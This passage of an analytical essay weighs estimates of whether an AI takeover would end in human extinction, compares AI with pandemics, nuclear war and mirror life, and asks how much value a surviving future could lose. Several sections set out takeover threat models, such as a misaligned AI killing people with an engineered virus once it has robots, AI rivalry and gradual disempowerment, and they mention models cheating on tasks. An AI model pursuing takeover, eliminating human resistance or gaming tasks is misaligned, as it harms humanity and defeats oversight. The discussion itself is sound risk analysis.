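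MacAskill put the chance that the human species continues past 2100 if AI disempowers humanity at over 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. His figure isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's, which covers a longer period and leaves out cases in which AIs gain power through deals with humans that they largely honour. MacAskill's includes cases in which people in general would feel fine about what had happened, and he expects most cases of disempowerment to be like that.

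### Would slight concern be enough?

A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that an AI that cares slightly about people won't necessarily give up a small share of its resources to spare them. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her grocery budget on apples. Similarly, if sparing the Earth means giving up one galaxy out of a billion, the AI still loses a hundred billion stars, and it will take them if it values them more than sparing the Earth.

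Greenblatt replied that he meant a kind of concern that would lead an AI to actually make the small sacrifice, such as respect for the wishes of beings who already exist. He thought even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. But humans are the only example anyone has, and AI developers don't produce minds the way evolution and upbringing do. Another reader put the chance that AIs would have any reason to spare people, including trade, at no more than 10% to 15%. By Greenblatt's reasoning, that estimate would raise E to 85% or more.

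In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose for the sake of argument that an AI did pick up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and spent a billionth of the universe on it. They expect its other preferences to distort that one, as human values distort conservation. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, they point out that people campaign for pandas but let the giant earwig die out. Many people would also alter the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, if they had the technology. An AI might similarly preserve a version of humanity that no longer has music or loneliness. Or it might upload everyone into a simulation and leave them there, and the first person to master the system would become its permanent dictator.

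This is a good argument against assuming that survivors would have decent lives, but a weaker one for extinction, because MacAskill's definition of humanity includes edited humans and uploaded minds. Greenblatt would count many of the same people as dead, and Soares doesn't count an optimised facsimile of humanity as survival. Some of the disagreement about E is therefore about what counts as survival.

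The remaining question is whether an AI would have any such preference at all. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it. They don't rule out survival, but in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. Present systems give some reason to doubt that level of confidence. As Hutchinson notes, developers train these systems on huge amounts of human writing, and when the systems' goals differ from ours, the difference is often easy to understand, as when a model cheats to finish a task. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that behaviour in training reveals little about what a system will do once it can reshape the world. That is true, but it supports uncertainty about E more than an estimate near 100%.

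### Resistance, rivals and haste

The argument that an AI would spare people because they need only a billionth of the universe's resources applies to an AI that has already won. While an AI is still fighting for control, sparing people might lead it to lose everything, so it has to weigh that risk as well as the resources they would use.

Humans could threaten a misaligned AI by launching missiles, sabotaging its infrastructure or building a competitor. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that a humanity that had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing people would be easier than guarding against this forever. A commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every living person would take far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. That may be right for an AI in secure control, but it doesn't apply to one only slightly more capable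 than humanity. Once such an AI had enough robots to do without human workers, killing people with an engineered virus might look like its safest plan.

Greenblatt compared AI takeovers with human coups, which usually kill few people because bloodshed tends to make a coup harder. The comparison is weak because, as his critics pointed out, coup leaders need people to govern, or at least foreign buyers for the country's minerals, and an AI might need neither. But Greenblatt also argued that an AI gaining power gradually would have little use for mass killing at any stage, since it would provoke a dangerous response early on and be unnecessary by the end.

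Rivalry between AIs is harder to dismiss as a reason people might die out. An AI that slowed down by a few days to protect people could lose a large part of its share to rivals that didn't, even though they would all lose almost nothing if they slowed down together. Christiano thought in 2023 that this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares disagreed because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. Gradual progress with many competing AIs might therefore give people more time to prevent a takeover but make one deadlier if it happened. MacAskill's point that only a tiny fraction of AIs need to care about humans for people to survive is also less reassuring if AIs are at war, since the few that care would have to protect people from all the others.

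Impatience could have the same effect in a single AI. If it cared much more about next month than about the distant future, even a short delay would seem a serious loss. Greenblatt accepted this, but noted that such an AI would usually have less to gain from taking over and more reason to accept a deal with humans. He also conceded that an AI might want to save people but never get around to it, just as human organisations rarely do a good job on tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work.

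### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John-Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, argued that superintelligence will probably kill either very few people or nearly all of them. He reasoned that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and would either stop the AI before it became too strong or be exterminated because they were a threat. Levin also argued that societies tend to withstand attack until their defences fail, and then suffer enormous losses, as when a pandemic overwhelms the hospitals. An AI able to kill half of humanity could probably soon kill all of it many times over, so stopping halfway would take an unlikely combination of abilities and aims.

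He gave a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions. He calculated that a takeover would kill 89% of people on average.

The 89% figure shows where Levin and Greenblatt really disagree. If takeovers make up the 29% and the 8%, and the middle group (the 8%) loses half of humanity on average, the result is (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89%. That leaves almost no takeovers among the outcomes with few deaths, so Levin seems to expect most people to live mainly in cases where AI never takes control.

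Greenblatt's 50% is an average, so it is compatible with intermediate death tolls being unlikely. It could reflect an even chance that everyone dies or nobody does. He and Levin disagree about whether an AI that had taken control would kill nearly everyone. Levin thinks it would, mainly because people would resist. This argument is strongest if people notice the danger while they can still act, since an AI that had already disarmed them would have much less to fear. Levin's figures also group extinction with the survival of a few thousand captives, so they imply only that extinction follows at most 78% (29 ÷ 37) of takeovers. The true share could be much lower.

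A patient AI in secure control might well keep some people alive, but one fighting for its existence might not. Nobody knows which situation is more likely, so E could reasonably be anywhere from about 10% to well over 50%.

### What difference it makes

Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 20%. Multiplying by E gives the chance that a takeover happens and humanity dies out.

| Chance of extinction given takeover (E) | Takeover, then extinction | Takeover, with human survivors | Total risk of losing control |
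|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 18% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% | 20% |

The risk of extinction is nine times higher in the bottom row than in the top row, but in both rows humanity has a one-in-five chance of losing control of its future.

This is why Greenblatt thinks it "probably shouldn't alter your actions much" whether E is 10% or 90%. Survivors would have no power, and he expects the long-run future to be much worse than under human control, whether or not people survive. Preventing the takeover would prevent both losses. Christiano and Soares disagree about how likely an AI is to spare people, but both say the answer has little effect on how much they worry about AI, because they care a great deal about what civilisation could become and a takeover would probably ruin that even if people survived.

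E matters much more to people who care mainly about those alive today, including anyone who holds the person-affecting view that Bostrom considered. For them, the average share of people who die matters more than whether a few survive. If the chance of takeover is 20%, an average person's chance of dying in one is 10% using Greenblatt's figure of 50%, and nearly 18% using Levin's 89%. On this view, measures that make a takeover less deadly could be worth a lot, even if they do nothing to prevent it.

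E also matters to people who think an AI civilisation might be about as valuable as a human one, because the deaths would then be most of the harm from a takeover, and to people who place special value on the survival of the human species. Hutchinson notes that human rulers usually have a use for other people and an AI may not, so a high E would give people with that second view a reason to fear misaligned AI more than a permanent human dictatorship.

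The answer also affects what campaigners can honestly tell the public. A commenter on Soares's post argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If the evidence supports only an even chance of death, telling people they will almost certainly die would mislead them about what they care about most.

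## Is AI extinction risk small compared with other existential risks?

AI is at or near the top of most lists of possible causes of human extinction this century. The first premise of the argument for a shift, that AI extinction risk is comparatively small, is therefore hard to defend if the comparison is with pandemics, nuclear war and other causes of extinction. It is more plausible if the comparison is with catastrophes that leave people alive, such as a permanent dictatorship. AI contributes very little to the risk of total extinction if AI successors count as survivors.

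### Other causes of human extinction

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known comparison in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, where he estimated the chance that each of several risks would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, later compared many of his figures with those from the Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters estimated only the chance of extinction.

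| Cause | Ord (2020): existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters (2022): human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | No figure |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | No figure |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards | 0.01% | 0.0043% |
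| Other known risks from human activity | 2% | No figure |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 3.3% | No figure |
| All causes | 17% | 1% |

Ord's figures are higher partly because he counted any permanent loss of humanity's potential and looked twenty years further ahead. But AI ranks first in both columns. Ord thought it three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, and the superforecasters gave it five times the probability they gave nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the tournament's experts also thought biological threats less likely than AI to cause extinction, with estimates of 1% for engineered pathogens and 3% for AI.

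The order changes for disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing one by 2100, AI 2.13% and pathogens 1.8%. People who consider nuclear war the greater danger may have disasters of this size in mind.

AI's lead over other risks is also less certain than the table suggests. The tournament rewarded people for predicting each other's long-range forecasts, and the fifth of superforecasters who did this best gave AI only a 0.088% chance of causing extinction, barely more than superforecasters as a whole gave nuclear war. But when a follow-up survey asked some superforecasters to assume that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, more than four times what the same people had given AI without that assumption. Since AI has improved faster than the superforecasters expected, the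 higher estimate seems more relevant today.

Natural hazards are the easiest to rule out as a greater risk than AI, because humans and their ancestors have a long record of surviving them. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites an estimate from that record of less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of extinction per year, or about 0.01% per century, which agrees with Ord's figure. The record could mislead if modern civilisation is more fragile than the small bands of hunters who survived earlier disasters, but the gap between AI risk and natural risk is far too large for this to change which is greater.

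Nuclear war could kill billions without killing everyone. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. One team of modellers estimated that a war between the United States and Russia would kill more than 5 billion people, though another team expects much less smoke. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said he knew of no scientific account of how a war with present arsenals would lead to extinction. But he thought the risk had risen since 2020, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads was due to expire in 2026, and work on reducing nuclear risk had lost a foundation that supplied about 45% of its funding.

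Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered, and the UN's climate panel had narrowed its estimate of the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide, from a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C to one of 2.5–4°C. Both changes make extreme warming less likely. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some dangers remain poorly understood. In one model, very high carbon dioxide levels break up a common type of low cloud, which adds another 8°C of warming.

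Ord saw some developments that raised the risks from pandemics and AI and others that lowered them. Scientists had produced several Covid vaccines within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years, but governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. He gave no new estimates because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed that much. In The Generalist's podcast interview *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he again put the total risk this century at about one in six.

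### Engineered pathogens and mirror life

Engineered pathogens are the strongest known rival to AI, and estimates of their risk vary more than for anything else in the table. Ord's figure is more than 300 times the superforecasters'. Different definitions explain some of the gap, but Ord also worried more about laboratory accidents and about biotechnology becoming available to more people. Few people want to kill everyone, but some do. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to wipe out all of humanity except its own members and tried to make an anthrax weapon. He also describes a "stealth" scenario, in which a pathogen with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anyone falls ill.

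Even so, two specialists he cites called the chance of full extinction from a biological weapon extremely low. *Critical review of The Precipice* argues that even if everyone agrees that the dangers deserve more attention, it matters whether Ord's figures are too high, because his book depends on the claim that humanity is passing through a short period of uniquely high risk. It's hard to see why someone would combine Ord's high estimate for pandemics with the superforecasters' low estimate for AI, which would make pandemics seem almost nine times as dangerous as AI.

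Mirror life could change the comparison. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed. All known life uses the same set of forms, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. In December 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating one. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's summary of their reasons, the immune systems of humans, animals and plants would probably fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and so would the organisms that normally eat bacteria, so an escaped strain could spread widely and cause lethal infections in many species at once.

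He reports no probability for the risk from mirror bacteria, and neither column of the table lists it separately. Ordinary pathogens infect a limited range of hosts and leave the food supply intact, but that reason for optimism does not apply to mirror bacteria. However, nobody has made one yet, and many of those asking for a ban are among the people best able to do so.

AI could also help someone design a pathogen or a mirror bacterium, and a resulting extinction would count under both AI risk and biological risk. Moving such cases from one category to the other could change the order of the top risks without changing the danger.

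Technologies that nobody has invented yet may be the other extinction risk that seriously rivals AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks they plausibly pose the greatest direct risk of human extinction. The superforecasters' figures for individual causes add up to less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Medians don't have to add up, but part of the difference may come from risks the tournament didn't list. Nobody can work directly on an unknown technology, though, so a longtermist choosing a specific extinction risk to work on would still rank AI first, or perhaps second to engineered biology.

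### Catastrophes that leave people alive

Humanity can lose control to AI without going extinct. In the earlier worked example, takeover with human survivors was three times as likely as takeover followed by extinction. That ratio would be reversed if humanity died out in three-quarters of takeovers.

People could also lose control of the future to other people. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed whoever controlled them, a small group could seize power in a coup, or a company or president could gradually accumulate it. In that case, the rest of the population would have little leverage. AI might also help such a regime last far longer than past dictatorships.

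Hutchinson explains why some longtermists now take this more seriously. If AI went from useless to superintelligent within days, nobody would have time to work out how to use it for their own ends. If progress took many decades, governments could adapt. At a speed in between, a few people would have time to see that controlling superintelligent AI would give them enormous power, and to plan for it, while governments were still catching up. She adds that the US federal government has been unusually hostile to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers than people might have expected at this stage.

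AI could gradually disempower humanity without a coup or a plot to take over. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they depend on people, for example as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Competition makes this hard to resist, since a company that keeps humans in charge of decisions may lose to one that doesn't. The loss of influence also spreads, for example when firms run largely by AI use their wealth to shape laws. People might agree to every step and still be unable to reverse the result.

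*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes a passage from *The Precipice* about "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future". The post points out that Ord never made clear whether his 10% estimate of existential risk from "unaligned AI" included this slide, or the deliberate misuse of AI by people seeking power. His estimate therefore can't show how much of the existential risk from AI is risk of extinction.

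There are few probabilities for concentrated power or gradual disempowerment, and they are all personal guesses.

- Ord gave 2% to a group of "other" risks from human activity. It includes dystopias, but also nanotechnology, aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments.
- Christiano's 2023 estimates leave 15 percentage points for futures that go permanently wrong without an AI takeover or the death of most people. He did not say how much of this was dictatorship or gradual disempowerment.
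- In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill judged it "quite a bit more likely" that something becomes locked in this century than that humanity goes extinct. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

MacAskill and Mogensen were also comparing extinction with any lock-in, and a lock-in could be good or only slightly bad.

Christiano's figures allow the fullest comparison. He gave 11 percentage points to takeovers that most people survive and 15 to other ruined futures in which most people are still alive, for a total of 26. He gave another 20 points to outcomes in which most people die, and extinction is at most part of that 20. By his guesses, extinction is therefore less likely than a catastrophe with survivors, though the size of the difference depends on how often an event that kills most people ends up killing everyone.

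These risks also affect each other. A commenter on Hutchinson's post suggested that a dictator might hand more and more control to an AI to stay in power, which would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. Some of the risk of dictatorship is therefore also a risk of later extinction.

Extinction risk from AI is probably lower than the risk of other existential catastrophes, but "small" overstates the difference. If the chance of extinction from AI is a few percent and the chance of the other catastrophes is ten or twenty percent, extinction from AI is still a substantial share of the total risk.

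### Total extinction and lasting change

The gap looks much wider when total extinction is compared with any lasting change in the value of the future. Moorhouse put total extinction this century at much less than 1%, and in March 2025 MacAskill guessed 1% to 5% for passing a point of no return. In May 2026, in the discussion under Hutchinson's post, MacAskill guessed that there is a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance of an event by then that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation.

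His lower number seems to have fallen, although it covers more outcomes. The chance that life never spreads to the stars should be at least as high as the chance of total extinction, because it also includes futures in which a civilisation survives but never spreads. He may have changed his mind between the two discussions, or the difference may only reflect how rough both guesses were, since he introduced the first one with "idk".

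We can't infer much about AI safety from the contrast between 1% and 50%, because an AI takeover counts toward the 50%. Someone who thinks a takeover would ruin the future could accept both of his numbers and still put preventing a takeover first.

The two numbers also don't measure the size of the effect. Extinction loses everything, while an event that "meaningfully affects" the future might change its value only slightly. A 50% chance of some lasting change matters as much in expectation as a 1% chance of losing everything only if the change is worth, on average, 2% of the future's value. MacAskill accepts a further discount because people can't foresee most long-run effects, but he doesn't think the discount is large enough to reverse the comparison.

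One reason for MacAskill's low estimate of total extinction is that humanity might be replaced. He and Forethought think that if *Homo sapiens* alone disappeared, another species on Earth would more likely than not evolve high intelligence (MacAskill 2026, *Supplement*). They also think it about as likely as not that aliens would settle the space humanity would have used.

### Would intelligence evolve again?

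The best-known argument that it wouldn't comes from the physicist Brandon Carter. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) explains his 1983 reasoning. Humans appeared about 5 billion years into the Sun's stable lifetime of 10 billion years. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than that, humans should have appeared much earlier. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a strange coincidence, because evolution and the physics of stars aren't directly related. Carter concluded that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so it never appears on most planets and tends to appear late on the few where it does.

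He explained this by supposing that evolution has to pass through one or more "hard steps", which he later defined in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) as steps that are "against the odds within the allowed time". The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. So on planets where all the steps happen, the last one comes, on average, *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the habitable period, which is halfway for one step and four-fifths of the way for four.

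Scientists now expect land plants to die out in 1 to 1.9 billion years, well before the Sun's stable life ends. That means humans appeared about 70% to 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. This timing fits three or four hard steps better than one. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*.

A pandemic that killed only humans would leave the first four of these in place, so the chance of a repeat depends on whether the last one is hard. Every list of hard steps that Mills and colleagues surveyed includes it, and if those lists are right, the chance is low. Suppose the last step has at most an even chance of happening over the whole habitable period, with the same chance in every year. Then it has at most a 12% to 19% chance of happening in the time left, and "more likely than not" is much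 too high.

Mills and colleagues doubt that there are any hard steps. They suggest that humans appeared late because the Earth took billions of years to become suitable for them, for example by building up atmospheric oxygen. If a step seems to have happened only once, the first lineage to succeed might have stopped others from following. Or the step might have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out and leaving no trace. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis, until they recognised that an amoeba had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three species of this kind are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, biologists would not know about them.

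The last step might have a similar explanation. Much of what makes up human intelligence has also evolved in other species. Crows and octopuses use tools, wolves follow another animal's gaze, and many species pass on learned behaviour. Humans may have helped to drive the Neanderthals extinct, which would have removed the closest thing to a second example. If humans are preventing other species from evolving similar intelligence, human extinction would give those species the chance again.

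This weakens Carter's argument but doesn't refute it, and Mills and colleagues don't claim that it does. Their explanations also work less well for human intelligence than for the older steps. Humans can't have blocked a rival before humans existed, and animals had been evolving for more than half a billion years by then. An earlier civilisation might have left little evidence, as the paper points out, but nothing suggests that there was one. And if the Earth is suitable for human-like species only during a narrow period, a successor might have much less than a billion years to evolve.

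Mogensen's doubt is about cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what the last one made. In Tremlett's symposium, he relied on Russell Powell's book *Contingency and Convergence* for this doubt. Tool-using crows are only weak evidence against him, because crows have not built on earlier generations' tools to develop advanced technology such as radio telescopes. The separate abilities involved have evolved many times, but only humans and their close relatives have combined them into a technological culture.

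The chance of a repeat depends mainly on how long one would usually take. The figures in this table hold if a billion years remain and a repeat is equally likely in every year.

| Average time for a technological species to evolve again | Chance within a billion years |
|---|---|
| 66 million years (the time since the dinosaurs died out) | Almost 100% |
| 500 million years | 86% |
| 1.4 billion years | 51% |
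| 10 billion years | 10% |

Animals produced a technological species after a little more than 500 million years, which is compatible with any row of the table and doesn't favor the upper ones. Humans can ask the question only because they evolved, so they would find exactly one success in their past whether the step was easy or almost impossible. An estimate above 50% needs more support than MacAskill gives it.

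His low figure for total extinction may not depend on re-evolution, though. The superforecasters' figures for pathogens, nuclear war and natural hazards add up to only 0.09%, so the risk of total extinction from these causes would be far below 1% even if intelligence never evolved again. But if Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics consisted entirely of extinction risk, the risk of total extinction would be above 1% even with a 60% chance of a successor. Mirror life is harder to account for because it could kill many of the animals and plants from which a successor would have to evolve. A commenter asked MacAskill whether he had taken it into account.

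### Would aliens take humanity's place?

Even mirror life would not make aliens less likely to replace humanity, because they would not have to evolve from whatever survived on Earth. Suppose that any successor, from Earth or elsewhere, would use space as well as humanity would have. Let *r* be the chance that intelligence evolves again on Earth, and *a* the chance that aliens settle the same region. If the two are independent, human extinction destroys (1 − *r*) × (1 − *a*) of the future's expected value. With *r* at 60% and *a* at 50%, extinction would destroy only a fifth of that value.

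But the two chances probably rise and fall together, since both depend on how easily intelligence evolves. Suppose it is equally likely that intelligence evolves easily, making *r* and *a* both 90%, or that it is very rare, making both 10%. Each then averages 50%, so treating them as independent would put the loss at 25%. The correct figure is 41%, because the two kinds of replacement tend to fail in the same cases. The link isn't perfect, because aliens would have to pass through every hard step, while a successor on Earth would have to pass through only the last.

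There is also some evidence against the existence of aliens who settle other star systems. Even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is roughly a hundred times older than that, yet nobody has found any sign that aliens came here. Aliens from far outside the galaxy might still arrive, so this doesn't rule out replacement, but it makes the estimate of an even chance of replacement look like a guess. Nobody knows whether aliens, or a species descended from crows, would create anything valuable either.

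If aliens are likely to come, they also affect how bad an AI takeover would be. A pandemic that ended intelligent life on Earth would leave other stars free for aliens to use. An AI that filled those stars with worthless structures would keep aliens out, so MacAskill counts its effect on the universe as very negative, rather than close to zero as it would be without aliens. A longtermist who expects aliens to make good use of space should therefore fear a takeover by such an AI more than total extinction.

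## How much value could be lost if humanity survives?

Humans who keep control of their future could still lose most of its potential value. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity avoids catastrophe, at 5% to 10% of what it could be. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put it below 1%. Even the higher figure would strongly support the second premise of the argument for a shift, that other losses outweigh near-term extinction from AI.

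These percentages refer to a scale from Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), on which extinction has a value of 0 and the "best feasible future" has a value of 1. The best feasible future is one that goes better than 99.99% of the ways they think things could go. They define the values in between using gambles. For example, a future has a value of 0.3 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. They call any future above 0.5 "mostly great".

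A world could have very low value on this scale even if the people in it were delighted with their lives. For example, today's world with all the pain removed might be worth only a tiny fraction of the best feasible future.

### How one error could lose most of the value

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a society many people would call close to ideal could still lose most of the available value through a moral mistake, perhaps without anyone living in it noticing. Their example is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little.

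People have often failed to notice such mistakes. Most societies since farming began have had some combination of slavery, cruel punishment and the subjugation of women, and it often wasn't obvious even to the victims that these were wrong. Today farms keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries.

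Several of their examples of future mistakes involve digital minds, which could vastly outnumber biological people. If the law treats digital minds as software, most of the population might have far worse lives than necessary. If they get full voting rights and multiply quickly, they could soon control society, which anyone who thinks human values are especially important would see as the loss of nearly all value.

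People also disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only conscious experience matters, while others also value things like knowledge and friendship. At present both groups want much the same policies, because health and education help on either view. But an advanced civilisation could fill galaxies with constantly blissful machines that know nothing and love nobody. Hedonists might consider this outcome nearly perfect, while the others might consider it nearly worthless. If the hedonists are right, filling the galaxies with scholars and artists instead would waste resources on a similar scale.

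Moral views also differ on how many people there should be, how much suffering is acceptable for the sake of freedom, and who should own other star systems. Often no choice is acceptable on every reasonable view. These examples give good reason to think that large errors are possible in a rich and peaceful society, but they don't show how likely each error is.

### How shortfalls multiply

The damage from one error depends on how the parts of a good future combine. A society that fails completely at one of five equally important parts loses a fifth of the total value if the parts are added together, but all of it if they are multiplied. Moorhouse and MacAskill think multiplication is often the better model. For example, a utilitarian would say that a population of any size has no value if its members have no wellbeing.

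Even modest shortfalls add up quickly when they multiply.

| Score on every factor | Value with five factors | Value with ten factors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

In their toy model, each factor is independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth 0.03, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. One in a thousand reaches 0.48, which they treat as the best feasible future in this example. The average future achieves about 6.5% of that value, and only about 1.5% of futures achieve half of it.

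The 6.5% falls inside MacAskill's range of 5% to 10%, but it isn't separate evidence for that range, because the choice of five factors is arbitrary. The result also depends on assuming that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about wellbeing and population. In the extreme case, where a society gets the same score on all five factors, the average product rises from about 3% to 17%. The model also leaves out people who notice a shortfall and try to correct it.

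### Does twice the space mean twice the value?

On a "linear" view, a civilisation with twice the resources, used equally well, produces twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. A common-sense utopia around a single star would achieve far less. On a "bounded" view, value has an upper limit, so each extra galaxy adds less than the one before, and the single-star utopia might already be most of the way to the limit.

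Most people's intuitions favour a limit on how valuable a future can be. Few would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. On a linear view, even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future would be worth more than the guarantee.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are still hard to satisfy. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A curve is almost straight over such a small range, so in practice the view behaves like a linear one.

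To avoid this, the limit has to apply only to the difference that humanity makes. We then have to decide how to count bad things. Suppose good and bad things have separate limits of the same size, and one star system of happy people gets more than halfway to the upper limit. Then one star system of miserable people gets more than halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation that filled all 10²² star systems within reach would fall short of "mostly great" if the people in just one of them were miserable.

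The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. But then a future with a million galaxies of misery, and a million galaxies of happiness to offset them, would be mostly great if it also contained a single common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible, and conclude that a mostly great future is easy to reach only on a narrow group of moral views.

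Their conclusion relies on rejecting that group because it has a strange consequence, but linear views also have one, in the 0.001% gamble. Someone who finds the gamble harder to accept could reasonably keep the bounded view and its much more optimistic estimate of what survival is worth.

People who aren't sure which view is right need a way to combine them. The first four rows of this table give Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative values, and the last two apply those values to two plans they compare. The cautious plan has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future.

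| | Linear, no limits | Limits above and below | Limit above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| Cautious plan | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ambitious plan | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999 |

Someone who thinks the three views equally likely could average them, which gives common-sense utopia a value of about 0.53. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that anyone averaging this way would have had to cut the linear view's influence a billionfold in the 1920s, when astronomers found the reachable universe to be more than a billion times larger than they had thought. That seems absurd, and Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give the linear view more weight, though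 they don't claim to have settled the question.

### Would people come to agree on the good?

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Future people might likewise work out what is best and pursue it.

Forethought gives reasons not to rely on two grounds for hope: people already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, and most would say that moral attitudes have improved over the past few centuries. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them is weak evidence of what people would do with a galaxy once everyone was healthy and rich. People whose aims seem close now may then want very different things, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after walking ten metres each but may be very far apart after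 a hundred miles.

Past progress often came from victims who protested, went on strike and persuaded others. That isn't possible for chickens, people who don't yet exist, or digital servants designed to be unable to complain.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad logic, which cause much moral disagreement. But people would start from different values and might choose advisers who shared them, as politicians do now. They might also reject the advice. For example, someone might buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that a million years of ethical reflection would lead them to spend the money on strangers.

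Great wealth hasn't made billionaires more generous so far. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at 5%, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. People might become more generous if they ran out of things to buy for themselves, but advanced technology would also create selfish wants with no natural end, such as endless copies of oneself or a private collection of galaxies.

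Forethought's main argument applies whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truth may be so alien that people who learn it don't want to act on it, or that people avoid learning it. If there aren't, nothing would lead people with different starting points to exactly the same view. Even two utilitarians who agreed that only pleasure matters could disagree about which of countless possible experiences is best.

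A commenter on the EA Forum argued, more hopefully, that people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, should treat one another's opinions as evidence, so their beliefs should move closer together as they share what they know. This is a good reason to expect some agreement among such people, but Forethought thinks few people have that motive. Most care about particular things, such as their family, their religion or the environment, and would not give them up because of an argument against them.

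### Could they trade their way there?

Full agreement might not be necessary. Suppose most people want the Milky Way to become a common-sense utopia, and a small minority wants to fill the universe with as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes everything else, both get nearly all they want. The same resources can also sometimes serve more than one goal. People who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom could create beings who have both.

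Trade works much less well between groups that all want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes. Forethought's rough guess is that only about a tenth of the people whose wants grow in step with resources would have altruistic aims. If that guess and the linear view are both correct, people trying to act on the linear view would start with a small share and gain little from bargaining.

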